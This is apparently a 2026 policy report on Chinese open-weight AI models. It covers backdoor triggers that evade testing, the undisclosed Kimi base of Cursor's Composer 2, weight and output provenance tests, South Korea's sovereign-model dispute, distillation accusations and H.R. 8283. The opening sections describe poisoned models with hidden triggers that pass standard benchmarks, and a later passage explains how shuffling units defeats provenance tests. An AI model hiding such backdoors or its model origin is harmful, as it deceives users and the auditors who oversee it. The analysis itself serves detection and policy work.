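The reviewer will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it at least once would take about 3 million prompts. In a product that handles 5 million requests a day, the behaviour would occur about five times daily.

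A deliberate trigger can be far rarer than that. A four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10¹⁶ possibilities, so random testing has essentially no chance of finding it. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained also looked normal in standard tests. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the finished agents never misbehaved on a standard set of ordinary requests.

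Reviewers are more likely to find a problem when they can guess where to look. CrowdStrike found its effect because Tibet and Falun Gong were obvious topics to test. People who hold the weights can also search them directly for signs of a trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* proposes. This is a security advantage of open weights, since customers of a closed model can't do it. But the search is still a research technique and can't yet certify that a large model has no hidden trigger.

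### Backdoors in released Chinese models

CAISI, CrowdStrike and CNAS have not reported a deliberate backdoor in any downloadable Chinese model. CAISI measured weak resistance to attack and a political slant. CrowdStrike found a bias it believes was accidental. Remler argues that a backdoor is possible, citing what Western governments say they found in Huawei's equipment. That is a reason to check the models for backdoors, but it isn't evidence that they contain any.

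Hartford goes further and treats the fear as a sign of ignorance. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights at home, watch their network traffic and confirm that nothing leaves the machine. This is a good test of whether the model sends data to its maker, but it can't rule out a backdoor that would change the model's answers only when a trigger appeared. If the model controls an agent with internet access, a backdoor could also make the agent send data out.

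Many independent researchers study these weights, and finding a backdoor would greatly help their careers. None has reported one, which is some evidence against backdoors, though it is stronger evidence against crude backdoors than against carefully designed ones.

### What a review of the base says about its descendants

If reviewers find a flaw in a base model, that is a good reason to test its derivatives for the same flaw. A clean result is much less informative, because whoever builds a derivative can add new problems. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that had been flagged as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 named a parent model, but only 57 of the parents had been flagged too, so checking the parent for the same warning would have found nothing in the other 98% of cases. The study also found that 136 of the vulnerable models had served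 as bases for 419 derivatives.

A good result may not even carry over to the same company's next model. Remler cites a test of whether models refuse harmful questions about biology. Refusals fell from 98% to 6% across successive releases of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The scores recovered only after the results became public.

A reviewer who has the derivative's weights can at least start by testing for the known flaws of the models it came from, provided the reviewer knows what all those models are. A reviewer who knew R1-Distill-Llama-70B only as a Llama model would test for Llama's known flaws and might never think to request code for a customer in Tibet.

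## Early 2026: undisclosed base models and tests of ancestry

In March 2026 a new model from the San Francisco company Anysphere turned out to have a Chinese base model that the company had not mentioned. The new model, Composer 2, writes and edits software inside Anysphere's popular coding tool, Cursor. A developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests and found the model's internal name, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, in one of them. The name suggested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning (RL).

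VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor confirmed this within hours and that its co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement a mistake. Fynn noticed that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too, so a more careful launch might have kept the base model secret for much longer.

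The omission also raised a licensing question. Kimi's licence allows commercial use, but products that earn more than $20 million a month must prominently display the model's name. In November 2025, Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, or more than $83 million a month. Moonshot did not complain, and said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. That partnership may have had its own terms.

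### How much of Composer 2 is Cursor's own?

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If Moonshot used an amount *C*, Cursor added about 3*C*. The EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a new model is a third of *C*, so Cursor used about nine times the threshold, provided that it and the Commission count compute the same way. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi weights. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute for that version at 85%, or about 5.7*C*.

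Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published after Fynn's discovery, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor compared candidates on programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they would run. It then continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, and used RL to train the model to solve programming tasks well in a replica of the Cursor tool.

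Compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of Composer 2 is new. Much of the compute in RL goes to generating attempts, which doesn't change the weights. Cursor updated all of Kimi's weights during this stage, but the changes from one step to the next compressed to a few gigabytes. The full model has 1.04 trillion parameters and would take up about 520 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Small changes can still add up to a large one over many steps.

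Test scores show more directly what Cursor added, though the answer depends on who tested the base.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | No figure | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests how well models fix bugs in public software projects, Cursor's model gains 8.6 points over Kimi using Cursor's measurement of Kimi, but 0.7 points using Moonshot's. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor trained the model for this kind of work, so the gain is probably real for its users, but outsiders can't rerun the test.

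### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

Cursor's case helped to prompt an inquiry. In April the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to Cursor's parent, Anysphere, and to Airbnb, whose chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July they also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, conceding that Chinese open models can cut costs, allow more customisation and reduce reliance on a few closed providers (letter quoted in House Select Committee on China, 2026, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*).

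The committees published the companies' answers in a joint report on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and had put into use 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures therefore reveal little about how widely American companies use these models.

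DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models could take six months, because engineers had embedded it in a larger system. It said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen's foreword, from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, warns generally that replacing such models can take months, which fits the embedded model much better than the rest. The estimate is DoorDash's own, and the company has an interest in playing down its dependence. The delay comes from the software built around the model, so an embedded American model could be just as slow to replace.

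### What governments build on

Governments that want their own AI also tend to build on existing models. The think tank CNAS keeps an index of government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. These projects aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The index's first version covered 139 projects, of which 50 were language models. Forty of those disclosed how they were built: 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open model and 4 by both methods. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, relied at least partly on an existing model.

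In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) counts 36 uses of a named base model among those 23 projects, some of which used several. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. Qwen was much less popular here than among new derivatives on Hugging Face. One likely reason is that many of these projects began while Llama was the leading open model. Before 2025, only Singapore's SEA-LION used Qwen, but a new government-backed project adopted it in each quarter of 2025. One of them was K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner in AI.

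By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that most model projects with a disclosed base were fine-tuned versions of foreign open models, and that three-fifths of those foreign bases were American. But a record share of all model projects, about 40%, now trained from scratch, because governments worried that foreign suppliers might cut them off. The resulting models are far behind the best ones but can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than one of Meta's Llama 4 models.

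These counts depend on what project teams disclose. If a team built on Qwen and called the result home-grown, the from-scratch share would look larger than it is.

### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea had to decide how much foreign material a national model could contain. Its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to develop domestic models and planned to eliminate one after the first round, but on 15 January 2026 it eliminated two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI had the lowest scores. Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent.

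The problem was the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken the encoder and its weights from Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Qwen's.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the technical, policy and ethical parts of the ministry's definition of independence. A team had to train its model from start to finish with its own design, data and methods, although it could use open-source tools. No outside licence could limit control of the model, and the team had to follow open-source licences and disclose what it had used. In practice, the technical part depended on the weights. The Asia Business Daily quotes the government as saying that a team using open-source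 material had to show it had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. Naver had used Qwen's encoder weights without modifying them.

Naver argued that the encoder was a compatible tool that it could replace with one of its own. It already held the weights, so it faced little immediate risk of being cut off. But the programme was also meant to build Korean expertise, and a team that takes a finished encoder from Alibaba gets less practice at making one. If the encoder was easy to replace, Naver could have replaced it before the evaluation. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that Naver accepted the decision and said it would not reapply, even though the ministry planned to admit another team.

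Composer 2 would also fail the Korean test because Cursor started from Kimi's trained weights, however much compute it added. Under EU law, the same model would count as heavily modified. Regulators can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is "new", depending on whether they look at where its weights started or how much training followed.

### From labels to weights

The easiest evidence of ancestry to provide is a declaration, such as the optional, unverified label on Hugging Face. The internal name that revealed Composer 2's base model was also a label, and Cursor could have chosen a different one. Fynn's discovery was convincing because Cursor confirmed it.

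A shared design or tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is another clue that two models are related. Outsiders can sometimes check a hosted model's tokenizer by sending unusual strings and comparing the service's token counts with those of the suspected base model. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* says Moonshot staff found Composer 2's tokenizer identical to Kimi's. This kind of evidence helps narrow down candidates but proves little alone. Developers often copy a published design or tokenizer and then train new weights, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can replace the tokenizer.

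Comparing weights gives much stronger evidence, but a careless comparison can lead to a false accusation. In January 2026 the head of another Korean AI firm accused Upstage, one of the teams that advanced, of building its model on Zhipu's GLM. He cited a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between some of the two models' weights. Upstage publicly presented its training records, and the accuser apologised.

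The similar weights were ones that scale the signals inside a model. They are usually positive and close to each other in size, and that is enough to produce a high score. For two unrelated lists with the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*:

*cosine similarity ≈ m² ÷ (m² + s²)*

If *s* is a tenth of *m*, the result is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average first, so it would be near zero here. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver's encoder matched Qwen's on both measures, so this explanation would not have worked for Naver.

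### A test with a known error rate

A similarity score doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues addressed this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their null hypothesis, the claim the test can reject, is that two models began from separate sets of random weights. The Korean ministry required its teams to meet nearly the same condition.

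The test relies on the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Each layer contains thousands of units, and a developer can reorder them without changing the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and ordinary training doesn't favour any position. Unit 500 in one model should therefore resemble unit 500 in another no more than it resembles any other unit in that layer, unless the two models share an ancestor.

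A basic version of the test works as follows:

1. Measure how closely the two models' weights match, unit by unit. This is the test statistic.
2. Randomly shuffle the units of one model and measure the match again.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled copy matches at least as well as the original.

The p-value is:

*p = (1 + shuffled copies that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + all shuffled copies)*

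With 99 shuffles, none of which matches as well as the original, *p* is 1/100. If the models are unrelated, the original order is one more random order, so it has at most a 1% chance of matching best. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis at *p* ≤ 0.01 will therefore wrongly identify at most 1% of unrelated pairs as related. This holds even if both developers trained on the same data, which matters because most language models learn from similar parts of the web.

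The mathematics doesn't limit the opposite error, missing a real relationship, so Zhu and colleagues measured it by experiment. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and identified every related pair, including those with models that had had a lot of further training.

A 1% error rate is still too high for searching a large collection. Someone who compared an unknown model with 2.9 million unrelated ones, about as many as Hugging Face holds, would expect up to 29,000 false matches. The researchers can get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles. They pair each unit with the most similar one in the other model and check whether the pairs occupy the same positions.

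Someone hiding a copied model can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before releasing it. The copy still gives the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses pairs of weight tables, found in many language models, whose units must be in the same order. The test matches units between the two models using one table, then the other, and checks whether the matches agree. In related models, they agree even after shuffling. Unlike the first test, the second does not guarantee an exact error rate, although it behaved as if it did in the experiments. It can also find a single shared part, as an evaluator would need to do in a case like Naver's.

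Neither test would detect distillation, and both require the weights of both models. Cursor has kept Composer 2's weights private, so outsiders can't run either test on it.

### Testing a model from its answers

A tester who has only hosted access to a model has to compare outputs. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena did this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They sent the same prompts to a suspected derivative and its possible parent, counted how often the two chose the same next token, and compared that count with how often the suspected derivative agreed with unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed.

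That may be accurate enough to justify asking a vendor questions, but one in ten or twenty accusations would be false. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and Composer 2 has about 260 times as many. Long further training, hidden standing instructions and filters can also make a product's parent model harder to recognise by changing its answers.

The original developer can run a better test. Models tend to remember material from late in training more strongly, so a derivative retains faint traces of the order in which its base model saw the data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for these traces in over 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less. If Moonshot had shuffled its training data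 at random and recorded the order, it could in principle test a suspected product this way. It would also need to obtain, directly or through repeated prompting, the probabilities the product assigns to particular pieces of text, and some hosts prevent that.

### Licences and documentation down the lineage

Information about a model also gets lost without anyone trying to hide it. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They built family trees from the base models that uploaders had declared, and compared parent models with their derivatives.

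Derivatives tended to be labelled with looser licences than their parents. Models with restrictive commercial licences often had derivatives labelled as permissive or "copyleft", which lets people reuse a work if they share their own versions on the same terms. Many of these changes broke the parent's terms. For example, Meta's conditions still apply to a derivative of Llama 3 that is labelled as permissive, so a company that trusts the label could break them without knowing it.

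Documentation got worse too. Descriptions of derivatives were shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Derivatives also declared support for fewer languages, often going from several to English alone, although a derivative may keep abilities, or censorship, in languages that its label no longer mentions. Two derivatives of the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, so different uploaders were evidently making the same kinds of changes, perhaps because they used the same tools and templates.

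The study can describe only declared lineages. Models with no declared parent are probably documented even less well, so the true loss of information may be greater.

### Should companies have to name the base model?

Developers know which base model they started from, but outsiders can find out only through a slip like Cursor's or by getting the weights. An insurer choosing a coding assistant won't know to test it for Kimi's weaknesses if the vendor doesn't say it is built on Kimi. Vendors are least likely to disclose a base model voluntarily when buyers would most want to know about it. VentureBeat argues that Cursor's maker had good reasons to keep quiet about a Chinese base model, since it was valued at $29.3 billion as an AI developer.

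Cost is a reasonable objection if the law requires a model's full ancestry. A small firm may start from a merged model whose maker named no parents, and tracing them could cost more than the firm's fine-tuning. Naming only the immediate parent costs almost nothing, and a chain of such declarations would give the full history if everyone complied. The rule could let a firm answer "unknown" for earlier ancestors, and that answer would be useful to a buyer.

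Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure. Cursor tested several candidates before choosing Kimi, and a rival that knows which model it chose can skip that work. A public label might also scare off customers who don't distinguish between a model running in China and a copy running in Virginia. Still, Cursor went on to publish the base model's name and much of its training method, and two months later it released another model built on Kimi. Cursor evidently thought it could compete without the secret, though one case can't show that disclosure is harmless.

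The case for telling business customers and regulators the immediate base model seems good. They can use the name to choose security tests and check licences, and a confidentiality agreement can keep it from competitors. The case for making companies publish their data and training methods is much weaker, because a buyer can run most of those checks without them. The November House report recommended a broader record, an AI bill of materials.

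Any such rule would need a way to catch false declarations. An independent laboratory could receive a vendor's weights in confidence, compare them with those of likely base models, and report only whether the declaration was correct. This would have exposed Naver's encoder, and it would probably identify Composer 2 as a derivative of Kimi. Few regulators could afford to test every product, but random checks might be enough to deter vendors from lying.

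## February to September 2026: the dispute over training on rivals' outputs

A model can also gain abilities from another model through distillation, which copies no weights. Comparing weights therefore can't detect distillation, and the January 2025 export rule would not have applied to it because that rule controlled only the sending of weights.

A model's answers are only weak evidence that it was trained on a rival's outputs. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Distillation could explain that, but so could the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted on the web. Logs kept by the company hosting the rival model are better evidence, and in February 2026 three American companies described what they had found in theirs.

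### The companies' accusations

The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it considered the accounts a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

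DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. For comparison, 500 engineers who each asked a coding assistant 15 questions a day would produce 150,000 exchanges in 20 working days. Anthropic says the requests did not look like ordinary work because they were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable abilities. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train a model to avoid censored topics.

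Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and other details of the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while that company was still training its next model. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs, so outsiders can't check them. It also competes with all three companies and supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

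OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. None of the three Chinese companies Anthropic accused had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations.

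### April: Congress and the White House

In mid-April the House Select Committee released a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on the legal and illegal means it says China uses to build its chip and AI industries. The committee held a hearing on 16 April titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness, Yusuf Mahmood, testified that distillation lets Chinese companies produce models close to the best American ones without paying for the innovation behind them.

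A week later, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation official. In a memorandum of 23 April, he wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems", run mainly from China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that the resulting models only appear to match American ones, and that distillation can remove safeguards.

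The White House offered to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that this would worry any Chinese laboratory. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

In July, Kratsios accused one company, Moonshot, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

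### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named six Chinese companies. The table compares the agencies' allegations, as reported by The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, with Anthropic's from February.

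| Company | Anthropic's allegation, February | The agencies' allegation, September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 18 American models, including Fable 5; millions of exchanges from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data on reasoning and for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Not named | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 |
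| StepFun | Not named | Reasoning and coding abilities, in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |

The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known about the campaigns without ordering or paying for them, so the advisory doesn't establish state direction.

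The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious use, share intelligence about it, and secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A firm worried about this would have one more reason to run an open-weight model itself.

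### How much of Chinese progress does distillation explain?

Logs can show who sent requests to a model, but not what the sender did with the answers or how much those answers improved another model. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that this improvement is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, which is a weaker claim than the agencies made with the word "core".

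There is good evidence that training on a small number of answers can have a large effect. In DeepSeek's experiment, described earlier, a Qwen model gained much more from R1's examples than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned both the teacher and the examples, but a rival's model could also serve as the teacher. MiniMax allegedly had more than 16 times as many exchanges as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models.

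The answers are also cheap. Suppose each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, at $15 per million, a price Anthropic has charged for its mid-range models:

*13,000,000 × 10,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $2 million*

Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $22,500. The advisory says DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out data acquired through distillation. That may be true, but adding the cost of the exchanges that Anthropic found would hardly change the figure. The much larger saving is in research that American companies paid for.

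Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution who testified at the April hearing, called the campaigns serious but said that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He credited the Chinese laboratories' own published work, much of it on efficiency. For example, DeepSeek changed how its models handle attention, the step that relates each token to those before it. In a text of 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention compares about 5 billion pairs. DeepSeek's "sparse" version selects about 2,000 earlier tokens for each token, which reduces the total to about 200 million pairs, although a less computationally demanding first pass still covers all 5 billion. Z.ai has since adopted the method.

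This is strong evidence of independent work, because a teacher model's answers don't show how to build a cheaper model. Chan also points to Moonshot's design for handling texts of up to a million tokens and the large number of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences.

DeepSeek's early version of R1 is further evidence, since the company says it improved greatly through reinforcement learning alone. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, any developer that trains on the recent web does some distillation. Outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's account or Anthropic's.

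Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, at most six weeks before Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it to build Kimi K3, which was already finished. Pretraining a leading model usually takes longer than that, so distilling Fable could have helped mainly with the last stages of training. Moonshot could have distilled older models earlier in the process, as the agencies allege.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. A company that trains on a rival's outputs would lag in this way because it has to wait for the rival's model, but so would a company with fewer chips. Chan lists smuggled chips and computers rented abroad as other likely contributors to Chinese models' performance. Separating these causes would require training the same base model with and without the American models' answers, and only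 the accused companies have what is needed to repeat their training runs.

On the public evidence, distillation probably explains a good part of the gains in skills that developers add late in training, such as coding and tool use, and much less of the models' design and pretraining. The agencies may know more than they have published, but the public evidence doesn't show that distillation is the "core".

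### What existing law can do

American developers can close an account that breaks their terms of service and sue the account holder for breach of contract. But a US court judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The team that built Vicuna in 2023 trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Someone who trains on answers that other people have published may have no contract with the model's developer. US copyright is also unlikely to protect those answers, because it covers only works with a human author.

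Trade-secret law prohibits getting a secret by misrepresentation but permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. Distillation through false accounts resembles both. A model's answers are also hard to call secret because the company sells them to anyone who pays, and Just Security describes their status as a novel legal question. Just Security considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, a better fit when people use fraudulent credentials. Prosecutors would still have trouble bringing defendants from China to court.

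The government has stronger tools. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. Listing would make American chips harder for the company to buy. An article in Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then barring American cloud companies from renting them computers for training. It would freeze their assets only if they continue. The gradual approach is partly meant to reduce the risk that Beijing retaliates by restricting exports of critical minerals.

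Listing a company would not close the fraudulent accounts, and the company could still seek computing power through intermediaries abroad. Z.ai had already been listed for alleged military work when the agencies named it. Commerce does not appear to have listed any company for distillation by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for such listings in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

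To be placed on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies, which restricts defence purchasing, a company must have a military link. Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek. They could cite dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but these do not by themselves show a link to DeepSeek, because a contractor can download the weights and sell the army such a system without the company's involvement.

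### H.R. 8283

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a more specific bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. Their *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. To qualify, the use must also get round access controls, involve fraudulent credentials or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose of the use from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests.

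As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify attackers and require it to publish a list of them. The president could freeze their assets. A committee of agencies would also have to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks identified after that first assessment. The campaigns Anthropic described in February would therefore not require a vote.

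Under the definition, a customer that broke a ban on training on outputs in a company's terms of service would be committing an attack, even if it used its real name and paid in full. An American company could therefore widen or narrow what the government may punish by rewriting its terms.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks existing law is probably inadequate but wants changes that would protect legitimate research. CrowdStrike's study of R1, which involved 30,250 similar requests, shows why. A foreign university that ran such a study on a closed American model without training a model of its own would not be an attacker, but its pattern of use could look suspicious.

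The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. In June Huizenga tried to attach its text to another bill, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) records. On 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the act.

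A separate bipartisan bill would take a milder approach by having NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026).

### Is this ordinary practice?

Distillation itself is common, and the accusers acknowledge this. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The NSA, FBI and CISA call it "legitimate and useful", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Its legal position depends on who owns the teacher model and what that owner allows.

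| Whose outputs the developer trains on | Position now | Under H.R. 8283 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model's | Lawful | No change |
| R1's, under the MIT licence | Allowed | No change, because the bill covers only closed models |
| Llama 3.1's | Allowed if the name of any model it distributes begins with "Llama" | No change |
| A closed American model's, with permission | Allowed | No change |
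| A closed American model's, by an American rival against the terms | Breach of contract | No change, because the bill covers only foreign parties |
| A closed American model's, by a foreign company against the terms | Breach of contract, and possibly computer fraud if it used false accounts | An attack that could lead to sanctions |

Critics also find the complaint hypocritical. American laboratories trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking, and many of the owners are suing them. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that authors can sue American companies in American courts, while the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and are largely beyond those courts' reach. It adds that the government has a security interest in keeping these abilities from China's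 army, whatever the American companies did.

The answer is convincing about the use of false accounts but less convincing about distillation itself. A company that believes it may train on other people's writing without permission needs a separate reason to forbid others from training on its model's outputs. A contract can provide that reason, but it binds only those who signed it.

Distilled abilities can also return to the United States through open weights. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 models on Claude's outputs, and the American company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. If the allegation is true, some of Composer 2's coding ability probably comes from Claude. H.R. 8283 would not treat Cursor as an attacker.

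## June 2026: the United States applies export controls to a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a hosted model. Distillation requires only hosted access, but the government's stated concern was hacking. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

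At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (News Times, 2026).

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit over the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

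| Date | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General use | A few security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5 | Still off | Returning to the listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations |
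| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General use | Still limited to selected partners |

Fortune (2026) reports that the list of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (letter quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

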